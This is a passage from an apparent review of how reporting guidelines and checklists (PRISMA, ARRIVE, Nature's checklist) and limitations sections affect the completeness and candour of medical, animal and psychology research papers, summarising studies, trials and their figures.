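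They found larger differences between journals. Fourteen of the 300 reviews came from journals that specialize in evidence synthesis, eight of them from Cochrane, which has a strict editorial process. These reviews did better on half of the items compared. For example, 64% cited at least one excluded study, against 20% elsewhere. Journals that required authors to share data, or to state whether data were available, also had more sharing: 18% of their reviews shared some material, compared with 2% at other journals. These journals may attract authors who would have done more anyway. But the pattern resembles the one for CONSORT, where reporting improved most when somebody at the journal checked it. (It also means that 82% of reviews under a data policy of this kind shared nothing.)

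### Checking reviews that say they followed PRISMA

Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues (2024), in *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist*, sampled 222 reviews of health interventions from 2022 and early 2023 that reported using PRISMA. Only 67 cited the 2020 version, while 80 used only the 2009 version, which its developers had told authors to stop using. The other 75 did not specify a version.

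Ivaldi and colleagues then checked the 67 reviews against the expanded checklist, which breaks each item into its essential elements. A review met an item only if it reported all of its elements. On average the reviews met 43% of the items, and the best met 76%. About 90% discussed limitations of the evidence, but 12% gave an adequate search strategy and 7% adequately described how they had assessed the certainty of the evidence. Most reviewers warned readers in general terms that the evidence had weaknesses, but very few adequately described a formal method for judging how much those weaknesses mattered.

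The scoring was strict, and authors got credit for an item that did not apply only if they said so. This probably explains why only one of the 67 reviews met the item on changes to the protocol. In the study by Suda and colleagues, reviews that used PRISMA 2020 met 73% of items under a simpler yes-or-no assessment, and 48% described how they had assessed certainty. The two samples cover different fields, but much of the gap between 43% and 73% must come from the difference in scoring. Neither study found a review that met every item.

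Three studies compared reviews that mention PRISMA with reviews that do not, and they agree fairly well on the size of the difference:

- Suda and colleagues found that 31 reviews using PRISMA 2020 met 72.8% of items, compared with 68.4% for 100 other reviews.
- *Reporting Completeness of Systematic Reviews of Nutrition or Diet-Related Randomised Controlled Trials* (2026) scored 100 reviews on 114 details drawn from PRISMA and related checklists. The average was 53%, and reviews that reported following PRISMA scored about four percentage points higher.
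- *Quality of reporting of systematic reviews and meta-analyses in emergency medicine* (2019) found that reviews mentioning PRISMA reported 18.6 of 27 items, against 17.8 for the others. This is about three percentage points, and chance could explain it.

Reviews that say they followed PRISMA therefore report about three or four percentage points more of its items than reviews that don't. The 2019 study also found that reviews in journals requiring PRISMA reported two more of the 27 items than reviews elsewhere, a difference of about seven percentage points. A journal's requirement was thus a better sign of complete reporting than the authors' statement that they had followed PRISMA.

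None of these differences is a reliable measure of PRISMA's effect. Careful authors may be more likely to mention a guideline, which would inflate the difference. On the other hand, 78 of the 100 comparison reviews in the study by Suda and colleagues had used the 2009 version, so the study mostly compared two editions of PRISMA and could not measure the benefit of using a guideline over using none. Their conclusion that PRISMA 2020 "significantly improved" reporting is too strong. They also calculated their confidence interval as if some 5,300 item ratings were independent, although each review contributed about 40, so the interval understates the uncertainty. The evidence suggests at most that PRISMA may have helped somewhat, mainly with items that are easy to report.

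### PRISMA as a mark of quality

Many authors cite PRISMA as though it showed that they had conducted their review well. *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews* (Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) examined every sentence about how PRISMA was used in a random sample of 200 reviews that cite PRISMA 2020. In 55.5% of the reviews, the authors described using it outside its scope, typically as a guide to conducting the review. Some said that PRISMA had guided their electronic search, and one team referred to "PRISMA best-practice guidelines". Only 20.5% clearly described using it for reporting. The other 24% were ambiguous, often because the review authors wrote only that they "followed" PRISMA.

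PRISMA contains almost no instructions on method. It requires authors to list the databases they searched but doesn't tell them which ones to search. A team could search one database, have one person select the studies, and fully satisfy those items by reporting both facts. The review might still miss studies that would have changed its conclusion.

PRISMA's developers, Page and colleagues, write that PRISMA 2020 is not intended to guide the conduct of reviews and that nobody should use it to assess their "conduct or methodological quality". They refer readers to tools such as AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS for that. They do recommend knowing the checklist while planning a review, so that the team records what it will later have to report. This advice is sensible, but it may make it harder for authors to distinguish guidance on reporting from guidance on conduct. Østengaard and colleagues suspect that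 the name also contributes, since authors may take "preferred reporting items" to mean preferred methods.

Some of the misuse may just be loose wording. Østengaard and colleagues classified what authors wrote, and did not test whether reviews with the wrong description were worse. But readers can be misled either way. The overview of breast cancer drugs correctly calls PRISMA a reporting guideline in its text, but gives its PRISMA scores under the heading "Methodological quality of the included studies". The acne review opens its section on process limitations by stating that it adhered closely to PRISMA, which makes following a reporting guideline look like a strength that offsets the flaws reported there.

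### A trial of limitations sections in abstracts

Nearly all of this research scores the text of reviews. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) instead tested a consequence of reporting, namely whether disclosed limitations change what readers believe.

Yavchitz and colleagues selected 30 published abstracts whose conclusions favored the treatment under study and made two versions of each. One had no statement of limitations (they deleted existing statements from nine abstracts). The other had a statement of one or two sentences, with a median length of 27 words, just before the conclusions. They based each statement on the full review, looking for problems such as risk of bias, inconsistent results, small samples and unpublished studies. They also replaced the name of each treatment with "intervention A" and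 removed author and journal names so that readers could not rely on reputation.

One abstract was about chemotherapy for advanced urothelial cancer, a cancer of the urinary tract. It reported pooled results from four trials with 286 patients and concluded that intervention A made a response to treatment significantly more likely. According to the added statement, the trials were small and of limited quality, none was blinded or placebo controlled, and two had closed early. The conclusion was the same with and without this statement.

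The readers were clinicians who had been corresponding authors on published clinical trials. Yavchitz and colleagues invited 4,807 people by email, stopped enrolling at 300, and randomly assigned 150 to each version. Each person read one abstract, without knowing what the study was testing, and answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Five people read each version of each abstract.

| Question | Without limitations | With limitations | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
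|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the results | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Confidence in the conclusion | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.07 (−0.5 to 0.6) |
| Confidence that the treatment could benefit patients | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.7) |
| Confidence that the results could influence their practice | 3.8 | 3.8 | −0.08 (−0.6 to 0.5) |
| Whether the authors conducted the review rigorously | 4.1 | 4.4 | −0.4 (−1.0 to 0.2) |

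Including the limitations made no detectable difference to any answer. Yavchitz and colleagues designed the trial to be large enough to detect a one-point drop in confidence in the results, and the confidence interval makes a drop of that size unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. The rating for rigor was slightly higher with the limitations. This fits the suggestion by Puhan and colleagues that candor can help authors, but chance could easily explain the difference.

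Yavchitz and colleagues think the readers' expertise may explain the result. About half had written a systematic review, and confidence was low in both groups, so many readers may have assumed the usual flaws without being told. In the cancer example, both versions gave the number of trials and patients. If readers had already discounted the findings correctly, lowering their confidence further would have been a mistake. Less expert readers might respond differently, and so might the many invited clinicians who did not take part.

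The statements were also weaker than the ones Puhan and colleagues recommend. They named real flaws of the particular review, which made them more specific than boilerplate, but the format did not require them to give the direction or size of any bias. They also covered only the evidence, as PRISMA's abstract checklist requires, so the trial did not test how readers respond when reviewers admit their own mistakes. Most importantly, Puhan and colleagues had proposed both stating the main limitations in the abstract and adjusting the conclusion to reflect them, but the trial left the conclusions unchanged. It therefore tested roughly the first half of the proposal, which had little or no effect on expert readers.

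## Checklists for animal and laboratory research: requested or enforced

Trials and reviews were usually reported better in journals that checked the reporting, but those journals often differed in other ways too. Two evaluations from animal research give a closer look at what checking adds. At *PLOS ONE*, staff asked authors for a checklist but nobody compared it with the paper, while at *Nature* and its sister journals, editors monitored whether authors complied. Malcolm Macleod of the University of Edinburgh worked on both evaluations, which scored papers in similar ways.

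The *PLOS ONE* checklist came from ARRIVE, the main reporting guideline for experiments on live animals. The NC3Rs, a British government-backed center for reducing animal use in research, published ARRIVE in 2010. The original version has 20 items with 38 parts, from the title to the funding. More than 1,000 journals have endorsed it, apparently with little effect. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* (Leung, Rousseau-Blass and colleagues, 2018) compared papers on animal welfare, analgesia and anesthesia in five journals that supported ARRIVE and two that did not, and concluded that a journal's support did not improve reporting.

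### The request at PLOS ONE

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports the IICARus trial. Between March and June 2015, a computer randomly assigned 1,689 animal-research manuscripts to normal handling or a checklist request, balancing the groups by authors' country. Authors in the checklist group received an email saying that their paper could not advance until they had completed the ARRIVE checklist, with a page number for each item. If they sent nothing, staff asked once more and then let the paper proceed without it. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial, so contamination was unlikely.

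The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, 340 from the control group and 332 from the checklist group. For each paper, two trained assessors who did not know its group independently answered 108 questions, 100 of which counted toward compliance. A third assessor settled disagreements.

The trial's main outcome was full compliance with ARRIVE, which no paper in either group achieved. This result is not very informative, because a paper failed if it missed any one of the 38 parts, and the journal's staff had expected almost no paper to pass. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant parts in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group, which better shows how little the request achieved. Excluding the 31 papers whose authors never returned a checklist made almost no difference.

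Only one part improved significantly. The share of papers that described the animals' living conditions, such as temperature, lighting and food, rose from 52% to 74%. Authors can usually look these details up and lose nothing by reporting them, which may be why this part improved when others did not.

The trial could have missed smaller gains. Hair and colleagues designed it to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in compliance with any one part of the checklist, and they corrected strictly for testing 38 parts. For example, the share of manuscripts that stated whether the animals had been randomized rose from 29% to 42%, but this comparison was exploratory and the researchers did not test it. The request also lengthened the typical manuscript's time in the journal's office from six days to nine.

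### The Nature checklist

Nature announced its own checklist in April 2013, a month before it took effect, and acknowledged that journals contribute to unreliable research when they don't scrutinize results enough. The checklist had ten items and was later a partial model for the NeurIPS checklist. Its four core questions came from a 2012 consensus statement on animal research: whether the team had randomized the animals, whether it had blinded the people running the experiment or judging its outcome, whether it had calculated beforehand how many animals it needed to detect an effect, and whether it had left any animals or data out of the analysis.

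According to 2015 slides from the publishers' association STM, authors completed the checklist before *Nature* sent the manuscript to referees and updated it when they resubmitted. Referees could see the answers, but the journal did not publish them. In *Three Approaches to Support Reproducible Research* (Science Editor, 2019), three editors at the Nature journals write that monitoring compliance was sometimes frustrating but "absolutely necessary" to get the benefits.

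The main evaluation is the NPQIP Collaborative Group's *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019). It compared papers submitted to the Nature journals before and after May 2013, and matched each one to a paper on a similar topic from another publisher, usually from around the same date. Assessors scored copies from which a colleague had removed dates and authors' names.

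The table gives the share of animal papers that addressed each question, next to the corresponding figures from *PLOS ONE*. The two studies worded some questions differently, so changes within each column are more meaningful than differences between columns.

| What the paper addressed | *PLOS ONE*, no request → request | Nature journals, before → after | Matched papers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
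| Randomization | 29% → 42% | 10% → 68% | 6% → 12% |
| Blinding | 19% → 19% | 6% → 63% | 2% → 5% |
| Sample size calculation | 4% → 8% | 4% → 64% | 1% → 3% |
| Exclusions | 13% → 14% | 14% → 31% | 10% → 12% |
| All four | 1% → 1% | 0% → 16% | 1% → 1% |

The improvement at the Nature journals is very large for this field, though five in six papers still missed at least one of the four questions. The NPQIP group could not see the completed checklists, so it is unclear whether editors knowingly accepted incomplete papers or believed they were complete.

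The checklist had less effect on other kinds of research and on other items. In experiments on cells and tissues, 23% of papers addressed blinding after the change and 34% addressed sample size calculations, up from about 5% for each. Papers were no more likely to share computer code. Three of 14 relevant papers provided it before the change and five of 24 did after, although these samples are too small to support much of a conclusion.

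A smaller study by Han, Olonisakin and colleagues (2017), *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, used a better-matched comparison journal. It scored 20 animal papers from *Nature* and 20 from *Cell* in early 2013, and the same numbers in early 2015. *Cell* is similarly prestigious and recommended reporting much of the same information, but it had no checklist. At *Nature*, the share of papers addressing randomization rose from 15% to 85%, blinding from 35% to 100%, and sample size from 5% to 75%. At *Cell*, blinding rose from 5% to 30%, while randomization fell from 5% to zero and sample size stayed at zero. The *Nature* rates are higher than the NPQIP group's partly because the scoring was more lenient. Han and colleagues gave credit for details that appeared only in an earlier, cited paper, whereas the NPQIP group required every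 animal experiment in a paper to meet the standard.

### How much of the difference is enforcement

The *PLOS ONE* and Nature checklists differed in more than enforcement:

| | *PLOS ONE* | Nature journals |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 parts | 10 items, some with several parts |
| Who checked the answers | Nobody | Editors, and referees could see them |
| What happened to a paper that fell short | It went ahead, even with no checklist | No review without a checklist; editors then monitored compliance, but many gaps remained |
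| Other changes at the same time | None | No length limit on methods sections, closer checks of statistics |
| Evidence | Randomized trial | Before-and-after comparison with matched papers |

The *PLOS ONE* result is more trustworthy than the Nature result because it comes from a randomized trial. The Nature result could reflect other changes at those journals in 2013. Removing the length limit alone may have helped, since authors previously had to choose which methods to describe. The matched papers came from 198 journals, few of which had comparable staff or influence over authors. Still, a general trend can hardly explain a rise from 6% to 63% when the matched papers rose from 2% to 5%, and the comparison with *Cell* makes prestige an unlikely explanation too. Something the Nature journals did in 2013 almost certainly caused most of the improvement.

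It is harder to say whether the cause was enforcement or the shorter list. Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues (2020), in *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0*, attribute the contrast to both, and neither evaluation can separate their effects. Two other results suggest that enforcement matters in its own right. In the *BMJ Open* trial described earlier, every author had already submitted a checklist, and having a person check eight items still improved the papers. The *Journal of Neurophysiology* added clear, specific requirements to its instructions for authors in 2016 and 2018, but these evidently did not work by themselves. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* examined 580 of its papers from 2019 and 2020 and found that several practices had not improved or had worsened. For example, 23% of the papers included measures of variability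 without defining them.

Enforcement on the Nature model may be too expensive for a journal like *PLOS ONE*, which received about 44,000 submissions a year. Scoring papers is slow even for trained volunteers. The NPQIP group needed 17 months to assess fewer than 900 papers. On a typical question, its assessors agreed about 82% of the time. An editor who enforces an ambiguous item will sometimes demand the wrong correction.

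### Admitting that a safeguard was missing

A paper at the Nature journals complied if it stated whether the team had used blinding, so the large increases in compliance do not mean that most teams started to blind their experiments. After the change, 23% of animal papers reported blinding, up from 4%, and another 40% stated that the team had not blinded the experiment, up from less than 2%. These admissions account for about two thirds of the improvement on blinding and about four fifths of the improvement on sample size calculations. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among papers that complied, 47% stated that the team had not randomized, 55% that it had not blinded, and 40% that it had not calculated a sample size.

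An explicit "no" is more candid than silence about blinding, which leaves readers unsure whether it was done. It also identifies a specific weakness of the study, and it is probably true, since authors have little reason to invent a flaw. Han and colleagues take the many admissions as a sign that authors were answering honestly. The admissions do seem honest, but they don't show that the authors who said they had randomized actually did.

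The gain in rigor is smaller and less certain. More papers reported blinding and sample size calculations, but the papers in the NPQIP study were submitted within 18 months of the new policy, so many of the experiments must have begun before the checklist existed. Part of the increase therefore probably came from teams reporting what they would have done anyway. The checklist may have changed laboratory practice later. The editors reported in Science Editor that about a quarter of surveyed authors said they used it to a large extent beyond the publishing process, though those who responded may have been unusually interested in the subject.

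A recent follow-up suggests that disclosure can become common without much effect on the research. *Nature* asks authors about the sex of their animals, participants or cells. *The male default prevails in biomedical research* (Swift-Gallant, Galea and Cahill, 2026) examined 513 papers that the journal published in 2025 and found that 82% reported sex, either in the article or in the accompanying reporting form. In the NPQIP study, 52% of animal papers in the Nature journals reported it after the 2013 change, but the two samples covered different kinds of research.

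Far fewer papers used the information. Of the 321 that included both sexes, 146 did not say how many subjects of each sex they had, and only 38 tested for a sex difference in any analysis. Another 54 papers used only males, but just six concerned a condition specific to males. No paper that used one sex to study a condition affecting both said so in its title or abstract. Some explanations on the form were boilerplate, such as "The sex of animals used depended on the availability of the animals." Swift-Gallant and colleagues have no earlier figures for *Nature* on how often authors analyzed sex, and not every experiment needs such an analysis. But the form asked authors to disclose what they had done, and most did so without changing how they analyzed or presented their results.

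### ARRIVE since 2020

ARRIVE's developers responded to the *PLOS ONE* trial by making the guideline easier to enforce. ARRIVE 2.0 divides its 21 items into two groups. The "Essential 10" are the minimum that readers need to judge whether a finding is reliable, and they include the four questions at the core of the Nature checklist. The other 11 form a "Recommended Set", which journals can add over time. This set includes the animals' living conditions, the one part that improved at *PLOS ONE*, and the study's limitations. A journal enforcing only the Essential 10 would therefore check whether a team had blinded its experiment, but not whether it had discussed what a lack of blinding meant for the results.

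ARRIVE 2.0 often requires authors to report what they did not do. Those who set no criteria for excluding animals must say so, as must those who excluded none. Such statements remain rare in the wider literature. *Preclinical pancreatic cancer mouse models for treatment with small molecule inhibitors* scored 297 mouse studies on the Essential 10. Of these, 102 did not mention randomization, and only one stated that the team had not randomized. Just 11 fully described how they had randomized, and none fully reported its criteria for including and excluding animals. Some of these papers may predate ARRIVE 2.0, so the figures do not measure its effect. They do suggest that authors seldom volunteer that they did not randomize, whereas a large share disclosed it under the Nature checklist.

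Claims to have followed ARRIVE are also unreliable. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2023) sampled 250 papers from 2018 with at least one author at a Danish university. Eighteen contained a statement of compliance with ARRIVE, but none came close to full compliance. Three included a checklist, and some of the checklist answers did not match the papers. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of thigmotactic behaviour* covered 181 rodent studies, of which 25 contained a claim to follow ARRIVE and three included a checklist. One of those three still lacked a sample size calculation and any report of exclusions.

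ARRIVE's developers now advise journals not to rely on the author's checklist. Their *ARRIVE Action Plan* recommends that staff check each paper against the Essential 10, ideally after peer review, and require any missing information before publication. F1000's *A new arrival* says that the publisher's editors check papers before publication and that authors must also post the completed checklist publicly, a further step that lets readers compare the answers with the article.

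## Limitations sections in medicine and psychology

Authors filling in the checklists for trials, reviews and animal experiments mostly report facts about method, which they can look up in their own records. To write a limitations section, they have to judge what is wrong with their study and how much it matters. Most of the evidence on these sections comes from counting the limitations in published papers. These counts show what authors disclose, but rarely whether a rule made them disclose it.

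### How often medical authors state limitations

*Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, 2007) searched the text of 400 articles from 2005, the first 50 in each of eight leading journals. Only 67 (17%) used a word for limitations when discussing their own work, and five had a separate limitations section. Four abstracts contained the word "limitation", but none of those described a flaw that materially affected the article's conclusions. Ioannidis also read the instructions that 25 top-cited journals gave to authors. One journal encouraged authors to discuss limitations, while the instructions typically requested importance and novelty.

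The 17% figure is probably too low. An author who writes "patients who felt worse may have stopped coming" has disclosed a limitation without using any word for one. Of the same articles, 61% used words with roots such as "error", "bias" or "valid". Some of those uses were probably disclosures that the search missed, although many must have been routine descriptions of method.

*All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, by Gerben ter Riet and colleagues, used human readers instead. It took ten 2007 papers from each of 30 medical journals, and two people independently read each paper. Of the 300 papers, 219 (73%) mentioned at least one limitation, with a median of three and a maximum of eight. Only 16 mentioned one in the abstract. Puhan and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 17% and 73% to the more thorough reading, though the two samples also differed.

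About 62% of the limitations concerned internal validity, meaning whether the result is right for the people studied. Measurement error was the most common of these. The rest concerned external validity, meaning whether the result holds for other people and settings. The usual problem there was that the study had included only a select group of patients.

In 183 of the 219 papers that disclosed limitations (84%), the authors did not temper their conclusions to reflect them. Some may have had no need to, since some limitations barely affect the result, and ter Riet and colleagues did not report how serious each one was. But a comparison between types of journal suggests that disclosing limitations and tempering conclusions are largely unrelated. The odds of disclosing a limitation were 2.3 times as high in general medical journals as in specialty journals, yet authors in general journals were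 no more likely to temper their conclusions.

Industry-supported papers disclosed an average of 1.5 limitations, compared with 2.3 for other papers. They also contained fewer hedges, words such as "may" and "suggest" that soften a claim. These differences partly reflect the kind of research that companies fund. Of the 61 industry-supported papers, 77% were randomized trials, compared with 15% of the others, and randomized trials avoid some of the flaws that researchers have to disclose in observational studies. After adjusting for study design, sample size, journal and a rough measure of quality, ter Riet and colleagues still found about 0.6 fewer limitations in industry-supported papers. In the analysis with the most papers, the confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 1.26, so the true difference could be close to zero.

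More recent figures exist for limits on external validity, meaning reasons that results might not apply elsewhere. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* examined 533 clinical studies published between 2021 and 2023 in the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*. Overall, 63% reported such a limit, ranging from 55% in the *Lancet* to 69% in *JAMA*. About 52% generalized beyond the national populations they had studied. The two shares add up to about 115%, so at least about 15% of the papers must have done both.

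It is not clear whether disclosure in general has become more common. *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles* is a 2024 plan to count limitations statements in every original research article that the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published from 2002 to 2022. Hsu and colleagues, who wrote it, expect an increase but do not seem to have published results yet. Their count will cover only presence, the lowest of the five levels of disclosure.

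Their pilot test helps explain the low figure from 2007. They searched for "limitation", "weakness", "bias", "limited", "confound" and "caution". No pilot article without any of these words had a limitations statement, but every article with at least two of them did. A word search can therefore work well in these journals if the word list is broad enough.

### What psychologists disclose

In the early 2010s, many well-known findings in psychology failed to replicate. Critics blamed small samples and flexible statistical analysis, among other things. In *What Limitations Are Reported in Short Articles in Social and Personality Psychology?*, Clarke, Schiavone and Vazire (2023) examined whether the limitations authors reported reflected these concerns. They sampled 440 articles published in *Social Psychological and Personality Science* from 2010 to 2020 and sorted the 831 limitations they found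 into four types of threat to validity. The table illustrates each type with an invented experiment in which students who kept a gratitude diary later reported being happier than students who did not.

| Type of validity | What may be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | The data may not support the claimed relationship | The experiment had 40 students, and the team tried several analyses |
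| Internal | Something other than the treatment may have caused the result | Only the diary group met a friendly researcher each week |
| Construct | The measures may not capture what the authors say they do | The questionnaire may pick up a wish to please the researcher |
| External | The result may not hold for other people or settings | All the students attended one university |

Threats to external validity were the most common type of limitation, and threats to statistical conclusion validity were the least common. The number of limitations per article rose only slightly over the decade. The limitations these authors disclosed therefore barely reflected the years of argument about statistics. Some authors may have had less to disclose because they had begun to use larger samples, but a count of stated limitations cannot show whether authors fixed a problem or failed to mention it.

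A cynical explanation is that limits on external validity are the least damaging to disclose. Admitting that students at one university may differ from other people leaves the finding intact for those students, while admitting that the team tried several analyses raises the possibility that there is no finding at all. Clarke and colleagues suggest that psychologists should do more to improve external validity instead of apologizing afterward for the lack of it.

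Half of the 440 articles had a subsection on limitations. These articles reported 2.6 limitations on average, compared with 1.2 in the articles without one. This difference does not show that requiring a subsection would double disclosure. The journal did not make everyone write one, so in many cases the authors presumably decided for themselves. Authors with four limitations to discuss have more reason to add a heading than authors with one, and candid authors may both add the heading and disclose more. A demanding reviewer could also have asked for the subsection and supplied some of its contents.

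The heading may also make limitations easier for coders to recognize, which could explain some of the difference between 2.6 and 1.2. A sentence such as "all participants were students" is clearly a limitation under that heading, but it could pass for plain description in the middle of a discussion.

Researchers could get a better estimate by studying a journal that began requiring the section on a known date, or by assigning the requirement to manuscripts at random. The conferences ACL and EMNLP require the section for papers on language processing. Even if papers reported clearly more limitations after such a rule, the added limitations might not be the important ones.

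### What peer review adds

Reviewers and editors can require authors to add limitations they left out. In a 1994 study, Steven Goodman and colleagues had assessors score manuscripts at *Annals of Internal Medicine* before and after peer review and editing, without telling them which version they were reading. Of the 34 aspects of quality scored, the acknowledgment of limitations was the weakest at submission. It was also among those that improved most, according to ter Riet and colleagues, but it remained one of the weaker aspects after review.

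Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet (2019), in *Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They used software to compare the submitted and published discussion sections of 446 randomized trial reports, published in 2015 in *BMJ Open* and 27 BioMed Central journals, all of which make their peer review public. The software identified limitation sentences with about 92% accuracy and counted hedges from a list of 190.

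| Measure | Submitted manuscript | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of limitation sentences | 2.48 | 3.87 |
| Papers with no limitation sentence | 202 (45%) | 147 (33%) |
| Hedges per 100 words | 2.06 | 2.13 |
| Hedges per 100 words, leaving out limitation sentences | 2.01 | 2.05 |

The average paper gained 1.4 limitation sentences between submission and publication. Of the 202 manuscripts submitted with none, 63 had at least one by publication, while eight of the other 244 lost all of theirs. When Keserlioglu and colleagues adjusted for the journal's impact factor, the size of its editorial team and the authors' English, the gain fell to 0.62 sentences, with a confidence interval that included zero. That adjustment is hard to interpret because each manuscript had the same journal and authors before and after review. The unadjusted gain is probably the better estimate.

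The study had no comparison group of manuscripts that skipped peer review, but it seems unlikely that many authors would have added limitations unprompted between submission and publication. It covered only papers that the journals accepted, so it does not show how often reviewers rejected a manuscript because of a limitation, stated or not. It also measured limitations by counting sentences, so boilerplate counted as much as a specific disclosure.

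Peer review hardly changed how cautiously authors wrote. Keserlioglu and colleagues read the manuscripts with the largest increase and the largest decrease in hedging, and found that reviewers had asked authors to tone down some statements and make others less speculative. These requests may offset each other in the averages, so a nearly unchanged hedging score does not prove that reviewers ignored overstated claims. But it provides no evidence that the added limitations made the rest of the discussion more cautious.

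### Flaws that authors leave out

Checking whether authors disclose the flaws that matter requires a list of flaws from outside the published paper, and one way to get it is to ask the authors. In 2002 Richard Horton published answers from 36 of the 54 contributors to ten *Lancet* papers. When asked directly, they often admitted important weaknesses that did not appear in the published article. Ten papers are a small sample, and a team may have discussed one member's worry and rejected it. Still, Horton's result is direct evidence that authors sometimes know about a serious flaw and leave it out, as Puhan and colleagues suspected.

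In *A Comparison of Self-Acknowledged Limitations With Risk-of-Bias Assessments From Systematic Reviews*, Menke, Lan and Kilicoglu compared the limitations stated in studies with outside experts' criticisms of the same studies. They collected risk-of-bias ratings for 803 studies from 145 Cochrane reviews and treated the high or unclear ratings as criticisms. To make the comparison, they used language software to sort both the criticisms and the stated limitations into types, such as blinding or missing data.

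Nearly all the authors disclosed limitations. The software found none in 53 articles, and the others averaged more than seven limitation sentences. But the authors did not acknowledge 38% of the problems that reviewers rated as high risk. They wrote most often about their outcome measures, in 69% of articles. The high-risk problem that reviewers found most often was missing data, in 34%. The depression trial described earlier, with its 300 lost patients and its remark about other populations, seems fairly ordinary.

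The figure for problems of unclear risk was 53%, but this is weaker evidence of concealment because some of those studies may have had no flaw to acknowledge.

The 38% is approximate because it depends on software that can misclassify limitations. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic categorization of self-acknowledged limitations in randomized controlled trial publications*, trained software of this kind on 200 hand-labeled trial reports. Their best models scored 0.82 at recognizing limitation sentences and 0.70 at identifying the type, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Such errors could raise or lower the estimate. Matching by type can also overcount disclosures, because a vague sentence about missing data would seem to count as acknowledging a serious loss of patients. And Cochrane's reviewers, who usually work from the published paper, miss flaws that only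 the study team could know about. Because of these last two problems, the true share of serious flaws that go undisclosed may well be higher.

### Limitations sections as ritual

Some researchers think the limitations section has become a ritual that lets flawed papers through. Anthony DeMaria, a cardiologist who has edited medical journals for nearly 20 years and handled an estimated 35,000 manuscripts, describes the process in *The Limitation of Limitations* (2024). He writes that reviewers often raise an objection that the authors cannot resolve. The authors then list it as a limitation, which implies that the problem is real but too small to cast doubt on the findings. The revised paper goes back to the reviewers with a long set of replies, and the unresolved objection gets lost among the resolved ones. Reviewers only occasionally reply that the flaw is too serious to be merely listed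 as a limitation.

If this is common, some of the sentences authors add during peer review take the place of a correction or a rejection. The study of 446 trial reports cannot distinguish these from useful disclosures. DeMaria's account is one editor's experience and includes no count of how often this happens, but it is consistent with the finding that most authors who state limitations leave their conclusions unchanged.

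Listing a flaw instead of rejecting the paper can be reasonable if the paper limits its claims to what the flawed study can support. Authors cannot blind an experiment that has already ended, but its data may still be useful to someone who later pools several studies. Rejected authors can also submit to another journal, where the reviewers might not notice the problem.

People who don't read a paper rarely learn about its limitations. The Incidental Economist's *Methods and their limitations* describes research by Michael Wang, Mark Bolland and Andrew Grey, who examined 48 editorials, 54 press releases and 319 news stories about 81 observational studies from leading medical journals. Relatively few of these mentioned the limitations of observational research.

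Another complaint is that authors list limitations without explaining them. *Limited by our limitations* recommends describing each limitation, its implications, possible alternative approaches, and what the team did to reduce the problem, but finds that authors too often do only the first. The reasons it gives for authors saying little include journals' word limits and the mistaken belief that finding limitations is the editor's job. DeMaria has noticed that when authors do explain a limitation, they often explain why it isn't important.

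Most proposed remedies try to connect the limitation to the claim. DeMaria suggests asking reviewers whether a given problem can acceptably be left as a limitation, which would at least stop it from getting lost in the correspondence. Other suggestions are to grade limitations as mild, moderate or severe, and to require them in the abstract and the conclusion. Grading would be informative, though authors grading their own flaws have an incentive to choose "mild". The trial by Yavchitz and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a statement in the abstract will change expert readers' minds if the conclusion stays the same.

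In psychology, Hoekstra and Vazire's *Aspiring to greater intellectual humility in science* (2021) goes further, distinguishing between being transparent about limitations and "owning" them. Owning limitations means "foregrounding them, taking them seriously, and accepting their consequences," as Hoekstra and Vazire are quoted in Science News' *Scientists should report results with intellectual humility. Here’s how*. Researchers who accept the consequences will sometimes have to give up their main claim.

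In *Looking our limitations in the eye*, Clarke, Alley and colleagues (2024) advise authors to work through the four types of validity and ask what the best argument against their paper's conclusion would be, which they call the steelman principle. In the depression trial, the best argument is that patients who were getting worse left the drug group. After writing that down, authors can hardly offer "our sample may not generalize" as their only limitation. Reviewers can also think of their own best objection and check whether the paper answers it. But the advice is based largely on the team's own research and opinions, and it depends on authors being willing to argue against their own conclusions.

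### Whether disclosure encourages overclaiming

A more serious worry is that disclosing a flaw could make authors less careful, because they may then feel free to claim more than they otherwise would. The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), an experiment on conflicts of interest by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore.

Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a recommendation from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The experimenters told only some of the participants about this incentive to exaggerate.

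Advisers with an incentive to exaggerate gave higher recommendations when the estimators knew about that incentive. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough, so their estimates were worse than those of people who had been told nothing, while their advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel morally licensed to exaggerate once the other person has been warned, and that they may also exaggerate on purpose to offset the discount they expect.

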